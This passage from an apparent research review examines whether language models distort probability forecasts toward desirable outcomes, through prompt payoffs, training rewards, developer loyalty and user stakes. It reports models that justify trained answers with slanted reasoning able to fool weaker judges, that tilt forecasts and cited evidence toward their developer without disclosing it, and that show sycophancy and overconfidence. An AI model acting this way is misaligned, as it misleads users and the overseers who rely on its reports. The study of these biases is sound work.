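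Being assigned a side can also affect how much evidence a model looks for. In one experiment in *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), researchers told web-browsing agents just before a task that they believed a claim, disbelieved it, or were neutral. Agents in the belief group took 5.9 web actions on average, compared with about 7.3 in each of the other groups. An agent preparing a forecast for one side might similarly stop searching too early. But disbelief didn't reduce searching, so merely having a position isn't enough to cause the effect.

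When a model's assigned role gives it a share in the outcome, it doesn't reliably favour itself. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) put models in the position of different people dividing goods. Some answers favoured the model's own character, and others sacrificed its share to benefit someone else. These were choices about who should get what, not forecasts, but they are a reason to doubt that assigning a model a character always makes it favour that character's interests.

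## Do rewards and payoffs written into the prompt change probability judgments?

Payoffs written into a prompt have changed the probabilities that some models state. But nobody has shown that the changes favour whichever outcome pays, except when the prompt also told the model to play a hopeful character. The meaning of each result depends on what the payoff was for.

### Three things a prompt can pay for

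Suppose a model has read the launch file and believes the product has a 40% chance of meeting its sales target. A prompt could offer it points in three ways:

- An *accuracy score* pays more the closer the forecast is to what happens.
- An *event prize* pays if the product meets its target, whatever the forecast was.
- An *answer bonus* pays more for a higher forecast, whatever happens.

Let *p* be the probability the model believes and *r* the one it reports, both from 0 to 1. Under squared-error scoring, it earns 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the product meets the target and 1 − *r*² if it misses. Its average score is then

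1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and the score is highest when *r* = *p*.

An event prize of *B* adds *pB* to the average payoff whatever the report *r*, so a forecaster who cares only about the average still reports *p*. A risk-averse forecaster reports less, because a low forecast earns most when the product misses and she has no prize. If winning a large prize would make an extra point worth half as much to her, she does best to halve the odds she reports, from 40:60 to 20:60, which is a probability of 25%. Mayraz's cautious farmers had the same reason to predict a low wheat price.

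An answer bonus of *R* × *r* moves the best report from *p* to *p* + *R*/2. With *p* = 0.4 and *R* = 0.2, the best report is 0.5. Reporting 0.5 instead of 0.4 lowers the accuracy score by 0.01 but raises the bonus by 0.02.

The table shows what three forecasters report when they all start from 40%. The wishful forecaster reports honestly, but an event prize multiplies her odds for the rewarded outcome by 1.22, as in the earlier example of Mayraz's theory.

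| Payoff | Maximises average payoff | Risk-averse | Wishful but honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score only | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Plus a prize if the product meets its target | 40% | 25% | 45% |
| Plus a prize if it misses | 40% | 57% | 35% |
| Plus an answer bonus of 0.2 × *r* | 50% | 50% | 40% |

When a bonus depends on the model's answer, the model may report a higher forecast because of the incentive, without changing its underlying estimate. The giraffe bet in *Value Leakage* had this kind of incentive, since the model's own estimate decided who had to run. A higher forecast is stronger evidence of wishful thinking when the prize depends on the event itself, because raising the forecast earns nothing and risk aversion would lower it. A model that was both wishful and risk-averse could show no change, because the two effects could cancel out.

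The experiment also has to switch which outcome earns the prize, since any mention of money might change the forecast. The prize must not give evidence about how likely each outcome is. For example, if an insurer charges £100 to cover a £1,000 loss, a reader could reasonably infer that the loss has less than a 10% chance of happening. Telling the model that a coin toss decided which outcome pays would remove that clue.

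### Promising money for correct answers

The simplest incentive is payment for correct answers. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding three numbers, counting the zeros in a grid and solving a small sudoku. One prompt offered $0.50 for each correct answer, and another stated that the model would not be paid. Each model did each task 20 times with each prompt.

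The models got 68.6% right with the bonus and 68.1% without it. When the prompt also told them that they were human participants, they got 68.6% right either way. Each prompt received 3,680 answers, so an average improvement of 3 points would probably have been visible. (Several of the paper's p-values are above 1, which is impossible, but the accuracy figures don't depend on them.)

Belotti and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model cannot adjust its effort, because each query triggers a fixed computation. This seems too strong for models that reason before answering, which can vary how long they reason. But they had little room to do so in this experiment, because the researchers set reasoning effort to high where they could and capped the length of every reply.

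The result has little bearing on desirability. The bonus was for answering correctly, so it gave the models no reason to prefer a particular answer, and the tasks didn't involve probabilities.

What a prompt says about payoffs or values can change a model's answer when it bears on which answer to give. In *Exploit or conform?*, Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026) had three open models advise a user in a game where both players benefit if either one cooperates, but each would rather the other be the one to cooperate. The prompt gave the share of the community that approved of cooperating. As that share rose, the models generally recommended cooperating less often, apparently because the other player could be relied on to do it. When the prompt added that the user cared about money, fitting in and being consistent, the trend reversed. The models were recommending choices, however, rather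 than making forecasts.

### Can a model be paid at all?

Researchers who pay people for accurate forecasts assume that people prefer more money to less. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues argue that it is hard to justify assuming any particular preference for a language model, or to offer the model a credible incentive in a simulation. They therefore designed their main tests to work whatever the model's preferences are.

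The possibility that a model doesn't care about points weakens null results more than positive ones. A prize for an event doesn't make the event desirable to such a model, so an unchanged forecast doesn't show how the model would judge outcomes it might care about. But text about a prize can change a model's answer even if the model has no use for the prize.

Yamin and colleagues tested one accuracy score, a squared-error penalty. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, then asked again with the penalty stated in the prompt. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the answers to the two prompts differed about as much as repeated answers to the same prompt. Llama 4 Scout's answers differed considerably more. The measure squares the differences, so it doesn't show whether Llama's probabilities rose or fell.

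### When a score makes forecasts worse

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect of scoring. The paper mainly studies whether models disregard information from people described as Black, but one experiment varied the incentives.

In each round, a model judges which of two urns a coloured chip came from. A simulated participant draws another chip from the same urn and reports its colour, and the model states the probability that the report is true. Reports are true 80% of the time, but the prompt doesn't include this figure. In some sessions there is no score. In others, the prompt describes a squared-error score that the stated probability will earn, and the model either finds out after each round whether the report was true or never does.

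The smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, played all three versions for twelve rounds at low reasoning effort:

| Version | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No score | About 81% | About 81% |
| Score, truth hidden | 50% in nearly every session | 50% |
| Score, truth revealed each round | 51% | 76% |

The effect of a score with the truth hidden varied between models. It made Claude Sonnet 5 and the larger GPT-5.6 Terra more likely to answer exactly 50%. Sonnet 5 did so in 73–97% of sessions, depending on how the prompt described the participant, and Terra did so in 60–87%. Claude Haiku 4.5 became less likely to answer 50%, doing so in 10–27% of sessions instead of 50–90%. Claude Opus 5 did not change.

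Squared-error scoring rewards honest estimates, so if Luna's actual estimate was 81%, it should have kept giving that answer. It may have changed its answer out of caution. An answer of 50% earns 0.75 every round, whereas an answer of 80% earns 0.96 when the report is true and 0.36 when it is false. With this participant, answering 50% earns an average of 0.09 points less per round than answering 80%.

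A more likely explanation is that the score changed how Luna interpreted the question. Luna treated the participant as honest by default, but once a score was added, it seems to have required evidence of honesty, which the prompt didn't provide.

The sessions that revealed the truth support this reading. Arnold and colleagues report that Luna updated like the unbiased slot-machine learner described earlier, starting from 50% and answering (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2) after *s* true and *f* false reports. By the twelfth round, Luna had seen eleven reports, about 8.8 of them true on average, so the formula gives 9.8/13, or 75%. Luna's average answer was 76%.

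An early draft of the prompt also warned that hedging towards 50% would lose points. Arnold and colleagues removed the warning because it moved one answer from 50% to 100% in a pilot. Evidently, a sentence meant to explain the scoring can also influence which answer the model gives.

Neither a true nor a false report was better for the model, so none of this is a desirability effect. But an accuracy score can still distort a desirability experiment. If only one version of the prompt mentions a score, that alone could move the forecast by 30 points.

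### Payoffs that depend on the event

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They turned 200 records from 20 public datasets into short descriptions. One describes a 27-year-old student who has failed all nine courses in the first two semesters. A model reads the description and gives the probability that the student drops out, and the researchers average five answers.

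In a fresh conversation, the model gets the same description along with a decision about whether to provide academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. Support has the lower expected cost if the chance of dropping out is at least 100 / (100 + 1,000), or about 9%. The model gives its probability again and makes the decision. Other versions change the costs or present them as insurance, a bet, a tradable contract, or a choice between a certain payment and one that depends on the event.

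The six models were small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. Their stated probabilities shifted when the prompt included payoffs, and their decisions often didn't follow from the probabilities they had just given. Since the evidence was identical with and without payoffs, any shift beyond random variation must have come from the payoffs or the way the prompt presented them.

That variation can be large. Yamin and colleagues calculate the average change that noise alone would produce as

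√(2/π) × √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²/5)

where *σ*₁ is the spread of single answers with payoffs and *σ*₂ the spread without them. If both are 10 points, a model that ignores the payoffs completely will still appear to change its answer by about 9 points on average.

The measure also ignores direction. A model that raises its forecast by 5 points whenever the event pays gets the same result as one that moves 5 points up or down at random. Direction doesn't matter for testing whether beliefs stay stable, which was the researchers' aim, but it matters for detecting a desirability effect, which is a shift towards the outcome that pays.

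Knowing whether each estimate rose or fell would help to separate several explanations. A model that treats the costs as a clue to the probability should move towards the break-even point, which is 9% in the student's case. A model that picks an action and then states a probability to suit it should move away from that point. This could easily happen here because the probability and the decision appear in the same reply. A model biased by desirability should lower its estimate of the chance of dropping out when dropping out is costly, and raise its estimate for an event that brings in money.

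*Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (2020), a theoretical paper, models people as distorting their beliefs only when the payoff from their chosen action depends on the event. They then overestimate the probability of the outcomes that pay best. Someone who takes a certain payment gets the same amount whether or not the event happens, so her estimate shouldn't change. Researchers would have to assign the payments to test this, because a high estimate is itself a good reason to choose the uncertain payment.

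Under the same theory, a wishful thinker makes exactly the same choices as an unbiased person with a different payoff function, so choices alone can't distinguish the two. Someone who accepts a slightly unfair bet may overestimate her chances, or she may know the odds and enjoy the risk.

Yamin and colleagues also trained the small models to keep their original probabilities and choose the action those probabilities implied. The models became substantially more coherent, including on subjects and presentations left out of the training.

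### Are larger models steadier?

Larger models seem steadier. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 16 prompts about each of 1,500 cases, with 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. The decision prompts included equivalent instructions in different forms, such as acting if the probability is above 33%, treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or taking a bet at 2:1.

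Smolin and Wilder then tested whether one number per case, interpreted as the model's belief, could predict the model's answers to all the prompts. The predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80–95% of the time for the most capable models, but weaker models were much less predictable. If payoffs had erratically changed a capable model's estimates, one number per case could not have predicted its answers this well.

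A uniform desirability effect could still have gone unnoticed. Adding 10 points to every forecast leaves their ranking unchanged, and the main analysis fits a separate threshold for each decision prompt, so the thresholds would absorb a constant shift. A stricter analysis used one formula for all three forms of instruction and tested it on a form it had not been fitted to. The formula still worked well for the most capable models, which makes a large shift specific to bets less likely. But the researchers didn't compare bets that pay if the event happens with bets that pay if it doesn't, so their results don't give a value for *v*.

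Yongsatianchot and Marsella's urn experiments reversed the prize attached to an event, but they gave the probability in the prompt. There seems to be no published experiment that reverses the prize and also requires the model to interpret evidence.

### Rewards used in training

Points promised in a prompt may be of no use to a model, but a reward used in training changes how it answers. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) studies what happens when such a reward conflicts with later instructions.

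The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, on questions such as whether to take a smaller payoff now or a larger one later. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 replies to every question, each with its reasoning. Training then favoured the highest-scoring reply over the lowest-scoring one. Four runs rewarded recommending the immediate payoff, the delayed payoff, the safe option or the risky option, respectively, and a fifth rewarded complying with harmful requests.

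Howe and Carroll then gave each trained model about 60 new questions, along with principles that called for the opposite of its trained behaviour. Over the ten rounds, the models followed the principles less and less, and their written reasoning increasingly twisted the principles to fit the trained answer. For example, one model was supposed to recommend the option with the greatest long-term benefit but chose the immediate payoff, arguing in part that the later one might not be needed in a year. The pattern appeared whether training had favoured safe or risky options, so a prior preference for one of them can't explain it.

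Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated how slanted the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. When one of the researchers rated 50 of the same replies, the two scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within a point in 46. The reasoning could also mislead a weaker judge, the original Llama model, which sometimes spotted a violation when it saw only the answer but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. This happened more often as training went on. Gemini made that mistake on at most 2 of about 60 questions.

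The evidence comes from one small model and a single run of each experiment. For the four tasks about payoffs and risk, the prompt also asked the model to give its preferred answer before going through the principles, which could encourage it to justify that answer afterwards. A stricter prompt improved compliance, but compliance still declined with training in most of the tasks.

Howe and Carroll's reward was an answer bonus because it depended on what the model recommended, not on what happened next. If people reward hopeful forecasts during post-training, a model might similarly keep producing them after a user asks for neutrality, and support them with a plausible reading of the evidence. The user then couldn't rule out bias by checking that the reasoning sounds balanced.

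The experiment doesn't show that this happens with probabilities, because the models chose between options, which is partly a matter of taste, and never estimated how likely anything was. It also doesn't show that the models came to want the rewarded outcome, since a trained habit of giving one answer would produce the same replies.

An event prize might raise a model's forecasts when it is written into the prompt, but it would not do so in training. If the model earns a point whenever the product sells, all 16 of its forecasts for that product earn the same reward, so training does not favour the high ones. When the model can't influence the event, a reward can teach it a bias only if the reward depends on the forecast. Rewards for accuracy also depend on the forecast, but they favour forecasts close to *p*.

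Researchers could extend Howe and Carroll's design to forecasts by training two copies of a model on the same case files, one with a bonus for high probabilities and the other with a bonus for low ones. They could then tell both copies to be neutral, ask for forecasts on new files, and offer both the same bets. If the copies gave different percentages but accepted the same bets, training would have changed the probabilities they report but not their underlying estimates.

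## Can models forecast the risks and progress of AI impartially?

There is too little evidence to say whether models can forecast the risks and progress of AI impartially. Some Claude models shift their forecasts by a few points in favour of Anthropic, the company that makes them, and many models' estimates of pay for AI jobs are higher than official records suggest. Both findings have possible explanations other than desirability, and nobody can check forecasts of the largest risks against an outcome.

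A language model asked how fast AI will improve or how dangerous it will become is forecasting its own kind of technology, and its developer profits from some answers. We would want a human analyst in that position to disclose a conflict of interest.

### Which answer would be self-serving?

It is hard to say in advance which way a model's forecasts about AI would be biased. A low estimate of the risk from AI reassures customers and regulators, but a high one implies that the product is powerful and could improve the image of a developer that presents itself as unusually careful. A forecast of fast progress may attract both investors and regulation. If a model had interests of its own, they might differ from its developer's, since fast progress means that a newer model replaces it sooner.

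Anyone who already suspects bias can therefore read self-interest into almost any forecast. To test for bias fairly, researchers have to decide beforehand who would benefit from each answer, or vary who benefits while keeping the evidence the same.

### AI jobs and AI degrees

Salary estimates are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe because official salary records exist. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) used records of 2,004 American jobs for which employers had applied to hire foreign workers. Half the jobs had titles that indicated AI work. The researchers matched these with other jobs from the same year, state, industry, occupation code and official pay level. Eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, estimated each salary from details such as the title, occupation and location.

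On average, the models overestimated the salaries of AI jobs by 11.0% and those of the matched jobs by 3.5%. The gap averaged 7.5 percentage points and ranged from 4.6 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.9 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The researchers also swapped the job titles within 495 pairs of jobs and left every other detail unchanged. An AI title raised the models' salary estimates by 10.2%. In the records, the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more than their matches, so the models overestimated the relative pay of AI jobs by about 7% (1.102 / 1.027 = 1.073).

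But 2.7% may be too low a benchmark. It comes from the *prevailing wage*, the official minimum an employer must pay for a given occupation, area and skill level. That minimum depends little on the job title, but the prompt asked for the salary. An employer may well pay a machine-learning engineer more than another programmer with the same prevailing wage. If so, part of the models' premium is accurate. The government files also record the pay that employers reported, and comparing the models' estimates with those figures would show how large this part is.

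The researchers found a similar pattern in education. The models estimated how many degrees and certificates a college programme had awarded in one year, based on its subject, the college's size and region, and the previous year's number. Half of the 608 records came from AI programmes and half from 15 neighbouring fields, such as computer science and cybersecurity. The models overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by about 28% more than those for the other fields.

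That percentage may represent only a few degrees. About a third of the programmes awarded no degrees, so the researchers added one to every count before calculating ratios. If a model guessed one degree for such a programme, the ratio would be (1 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 2, as if the model had doubled the true figure. The excess fell to about 15% among programmes with a record from the previous year, so it probably arises partly because many AI programmes are new.

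The results don't show that models favour AI because they are AI, since nobody in these prompts gains from a high estimate. A simpler explanation is that the training text is enthusiastic about AI. For example, articles about AI careers may dwell on the best-paid jobs. Trabelsi and colleagues consider this explanation and two others, that system prompts usually tell a model it is an AI assistant and that post-training may reward answers that sound ambitious.

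Comparing AI with other computing programmes helps to rule out a general bias towards high technology, but not a bias towards whatever is fashionable, because database administration and IT project management get far less hype than AI. Quantum computing would be a better comparison. If "quantum" in a job title inflated estimates as much as "AI", enthusiasm in the training text would be the more likely cause. If only AI titles inflated estimates, and only in chat models rather than their base versions, the model's identity as an AI assistant would be a more plausible explanation.

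In the same study, AI appeared in 75% of the models' five-item lists of recommended investments, subjects, careers and start-up ideas, usually in first place. The researchers don't count this as bias, because no one knows how often AI should appear. The prompts also asked for the top or most promising options "right now", which favours whatever is popular.

### A 10% chance of catastrophe

AI researchers disagree widely about whether AI could destroy humanity, but models hardly disagree at all. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question came word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers:

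| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |

The models' typical answer is twice the researchers' median but well below their mean, so whether the models look alarmist or complacent depends on which average we compare them with.

The agreement among the 241 models doesn't make the 10% figure more credible, because their answers aren't independent. The models learn from overlapping text, which probably includes the results of this survey, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers trained the models. Models that copied the same sources would agree even if those sources were wrong. They could also agree if their developers all had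 the same commercial interest in the answer.

The size of the estimate is equally hard to interpret, because it can't be scored and the question itself could have raised it. Acquiescence would raise the answer to any question that asks about extinction, and so would a pull towards 50%. A model whose answers follow 0.8*P* + 10, as in the earlier example, would turn an underlying estimate of 1% into 10.8%. Kauk used a single English wording and no complementary question, so the size of any acquiescence is unknown.

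More expensive models gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Price is a rough guide to capability, so more capable models may recognise more of the danger, but they may also have learned more of what has been written about it. The trend is the opposite of what one might expect if models played down the risk to protect sales, but it isn't good evidence of impartiality, because a developer with a reputation for caution might benefit from a high estimate.

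Giving models more time to reason barely changed their best estimates but made the models less certain. The upper end of their 90% confidence range was 2.7 points higher at the maximum reasoning setting than at the medium one. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did, but they did not give higher estimates.

### Favouring the company that made the model

Betley and colleagues tested self-interest more directly with two prompts, changing only which company each one mentioned. The first is the earlier question from a would-be investor about the chance that the AI bubble bursts. In the second, the user quotes a post in which Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, tags an AI company. The user then asks how likely language models are to lead, within about a decade, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. The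 user adds that any company could achieve this, so the tag should be irrelevant.

Six models answered three wordings of each question, 1,000 times for each wording and company. The table shows how many points more favourable a model's average forecast was when the prompt named its own developer instead of another company. A lower chance of a crash and a higher chance of AGI count as favourable, and the three numbers in each cell are for the three wordings:

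| Model | AI bubble | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.4, 1.1, 4.9 | 2.6, 1.3, 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.0, 8.1, 6.5 | 2.2, 1.4, 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.1, 3.5, 3.7 | 2.4, 0.4, −0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | −1.0, 0.0, 0.7 | −1.2, −0.5, 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.6, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.3, −0.1, −1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.7, −1.3, −0.5 | −2.5, 0.4, −9.7 |

The two newer Claude models favoured Anthropic in every wording. The GPT models showed no consistent lean, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. The size of the effect depends heavily on wording, and three wordings are too few to estimate its typical size. The researchers also developed these questions by trying them on Claude models, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude.

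A model could interpret the bubble question as partly about whether the named company is a good investment, and some of Gemini's reasoning was about Google's prospects. That interpretation is much harder to justify for the AGI question, but two of the Claude models still leaned consistently one way on it.

Even so, the shift is not quite a desirability effect. A crash would hurt Anthropic whichever company the user had in mind. Naming Anthropic changes what the answer might accomplish, since a low estimate of the chance of a crash could encourage someone to invest in the company, and this makes it closer to an answer bonus than to an event prize. The method would also miss a bias that is the same in every version of the prompt. If a Claude model underestimated the chance of a crash because a crash would be bad for Anthropic, it would presumably do so when the prompt named OpenAI too.

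Users can't rely on a model to tell them about the bias. Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest when reasoning about the bubble, but rarely acknowledged that it had affected their estimate. They mostly didn't mention the conflict when reasoning about AGI.

A model's choice of evidence can also favour its developer. In another of the tests, a user with an interesting job had an offer of a better-paid but duller one, and asked only for relevant research papers. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape their jobs, which makes the duller job look better, in 50% of replies when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. A model that gathers sources before forecasting could slant the evidence in the same way, and a reader who checked only the final calculation would not detect it.

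Models from more developers show favouritism in their tone. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own company's controversies more favourably than other companies'. They found no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about xAI and entirely unfavourable ones about the other companies.

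OpenAI's models favoured the company in tone, but the two GPT models that Betley and colleagues tested did not favour it in their forecasts. Both studies tested GPT-5.5. A model's favourable tone towards its developer is therefore not enough to show that its probabilities are biased.

### Predicting its own success

A model's forecasts about its own work are easier to score because the results arrive within minutes. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though the more capable Claude models did so less.

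In a second experiment, the researchers offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for solving a task and costing $1 for failing. They chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them. By the ninth contract, every model still estimated its average chance of success at above 50%, despite the failures it had already seen.

The models' decisions roughly matched the probabilities they stated, so the overconfidence doesn't seem to be only in what they reported. Claude Sonnet 3.5's results are harder to interpret because it learned to turn down about half of the contracts, while its stated chance of success fell much less. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, but the model's underlying estimate may also have fallen further than the one it stated.

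The payment could have made success desirable, but the models were also overconfident in the first experiment, which offered none. Newer models show the same problem on longer tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult software repairs. Another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, both during the work and after reading the finished repair:

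| Model | Estimate three-quarters of the way through | Estimate after reading the repair | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Claude's estimates were too low during the work and far too high afterwards. A steady wish to succeed would not easily explain this change. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished repair reassures the reviewer because it looks plausible.

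In a test of whether models favor their own work, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own repairs 23 points more likely to succeed than another developer's, but Gemini rated GPT's repairs 19 points above its own. GPT's repairs succeeded more often, so both gaps may be partly justified. The models were also overconfident about other models' repairs, so favoring their own work can't be the main cause of their overconfidence.

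We can't tell from these results whether models overestimate AI in general. A model that overrates a finished repair may still underestimate next year's systems, because much of its training data describes earlier, weaker ones. Researchers could test this more directly by asking models to forecast benchmark scores (results on standard tests of AI), and could check the forecasts within months.

### Testing for a conflict of interest

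To test for favouritism towards a developer, researchers could invent a file about two competing AI models, one with a stronger record, and swap the company names. Suppose a Claude model gives the stronger competitor a 64% chance of leading a benchmark when it belongs to Anthropic and 56% when it belongs to OpenAI. Half the gap, 4 points, is its lean towards Anthropic. Some of that could reflect Anthropic's reputation, so the researchers should give the same files to a model from a third company. If that model leans 1 point towards Anthropic, reputation probably accounts for about 1 of Claude's 4 points. Acquiescence cancels out because both versions ask about the stronger competitor. Unlike the bubble question, this one asks about an event that is good for one company and bad for the other.

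To test whether models favour AI as a whole, researchers would need to compare it with another technology. They could give a model the same rising curve, labelled as an AI benchmark in one conversation and as battery performance in another, and ask it to forecast the next point. A higher forecast for AI might reflect knowledge that AI has improved faster, so the researchers would also need resolved questions about both technologies. Catastrophic risks have no such questions, but researchers could repeat Kauk's question for engineered pandemics and nuclear war. If models' estimates exceed the median expert's by a similar factor for every risk, their answers about AI need no explanation specific to AI.

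Researchers could also adapt the giraffe bet to forecasting by telling the model that its forecast has consequences for it. They could say in one conversation that the developer will retire the model if it estimates a risk at above 10%, and in another that the developer will retire it if the estimate is below 10%. In the version of the giraffe bet that set a good cause against a bad one, about 90% of the estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the side of the threshold that favored the good cause, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6.

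As with the giraffes, a shift would show only that the model slants its answers. To test its expectations, researchers would need to make retirement depend on the event itself, such as whether a competitor passes a benchmark. They should also run a version in which a different company's model faces retirement, since any mention of retirement might change the answer.

But a model may not treat retirement as bad, so researchers should first ask what it prefers. Betley and colleagues had models rate 100 leisure activities and then, in other conversations, choose between two of them, supposedly at random. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated strongly (0.82) with how often it picked each activity. A random choice should not depend on preferences, so this correlation is a sign of bias. If a model gave higher probabilities to AI outcomes it rated as better, that would be weaker evidence of bias, because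 some good outcomes really are likely.

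## Which changes at the time of asking reduce the effect?

Leaving a user's stake out of the prompt works better than telling the model to ignore it. Averaging answers over different wordings of a question removes acquiescence but not the effect of a wish. The evidence is mostly indirect, because researchers have tested these remedies on decisions, debates and revisions of finished work, not on forecasts for people who hope for a particular outcome.

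### Averaging the four answers

In the four-cell example, the file supports a 40% chance that the product meets its sales target. The founder's adviser gives a 53% chance of meeting it and a 57% chance of missing it, and the rival's adviser gives 37% and 73%. Subtracting each chance of missing the target from 100 turns 57% into 43% and 73% into 27%:

| What the forecaster averages | Calculation | Result | What is left |
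|---|---|---|---|
| Both wordings, founder's adviser only | (53 + 43) / 2 | 48% | The wish (8 points) |
| Both advisers, "Will it meet its target?" only | (53 + 37) / 2 | 45% | Acquiescence (5 points) |
| All four answers | (53 + 43 + 37 + 27) / 4 | 40% | Neither |

The founder can average over both wordings without working out who else cares about the result, but her forecast will still be 8 points too high. Reversing the stakes removes this error only if the opposite wish has an equally strong effect. If the rival's wish shifted his adviser's answers by 2 points instead of 8, the average of all four answers would be 43%, which is still 3 points too high.

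Averaging the forecasts given to users with opposite stakes also fails if mentioning either stake moves the forecast in the same direction. Phan and colleagues found that models gave a lower probability of an AI crash to both an investor and a short-seller than to a user with no stake, so the average of the two would also have been below the neutral answer.

Averages are also less reliable near the ends of the scale. If the file supports a 95% chance, the four converted answers are 100% (the limit), 98%, 92% and 82%, which average 93%. Averaging log-odds is suitable when a wish multiplies the odds, but it can't include an answer of 100%.

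### Leaving the stake out

A forecaster who mentions neither the founder nor the rival should get estimates of 45% for meeting the target and 65% for missing it. The second estimate implies a 35% chance of meeting the target, and averaging that with 45% gives 40%. This takes two conversations instead of four.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tests a version of this, called *self-blinding*, on GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B. The model removes the biasing detail from a question, sends the rest to a fresh copy of itself, and reads the copy's answer before giving its own.

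Their first experiment used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. The prompts gave the person's race and gender, and a blinded version of each left them out. The researchers compared the log-odds of "yes" in the two versions, using the probabilities that the model assigned to the words "yes" and "no". They then added instructions that might bring the answers closer to the blinded ones:

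| Instruction | Distance from blinded answer, Qwen | Distance from blinded answer, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version, given later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, and asking the models to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. The distances are in log-odds, where going from 99% to 99.9% is a move of 2.3, so a large distance can be a small change in the stated percentage.

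The instructions shrank some of the differences between racial groups and between men and women, but they also changed how likely the models were to answer yes, whoever the person was. A desirability test could miss a shift like this. If the correct forecast was 40% and an instruction made both the founder's adviser and the rival's adviser give 70%, *v* would be zero even though both forecasts were 30 points too high.

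The second experiment comes closer to testing the effect of a user's wishes. It used 60 disputes, such as one between roommates with different ideas about cleaning. Each prompt gave both people's accounts in full, labelled one "my side" and the other "their side", and asked which side the model would take. Swapping the labels reverses the user's stake without changing the accounts. When a given person was the user, the log-odds of siding with that person were higher by an average of 9.3 for GPT-4.1 and 16.1 for Qwen. The blinded version used arbitrary labels instead, such as "Person D" and "Person Q".

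When Christian and Mazor showed the models a blinded copy's verdict, the models usually followed it. GPT-4.1 did so in 83% of cases when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Qwen's rates were 94% and 89%, although the paper also gives an overall rate of 85%, which is inconsistent because it is lower than both. Some sycophancy therefore remained, but much less than with any of the instructions.

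Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The label "my side" could also have kept influencing the answer without anything like intent. Either way, a forecaster can avoid the problem by using the blinded answer without having a model that knows her stake revise it.

Leaving the blinding to the model is also unreliable. Both models had a tool for questioning a fresh copy of themselves and were told to ignore race and gender. GPT-4.1 used the tool in 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. When it did, a third of GPT-4.1's messages to its copy contained gendered pronouns. In the disputes, the models rarely used the tool and often left out information that the copy needed.

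These experiments tested verdicts, so the results may not carry over to probabilities. The glubbing experiment is some evidence that blinding also works for numerical answers, since GPT-4's answers did not shift significantly when the prompt left out the grades.

### Warning the model

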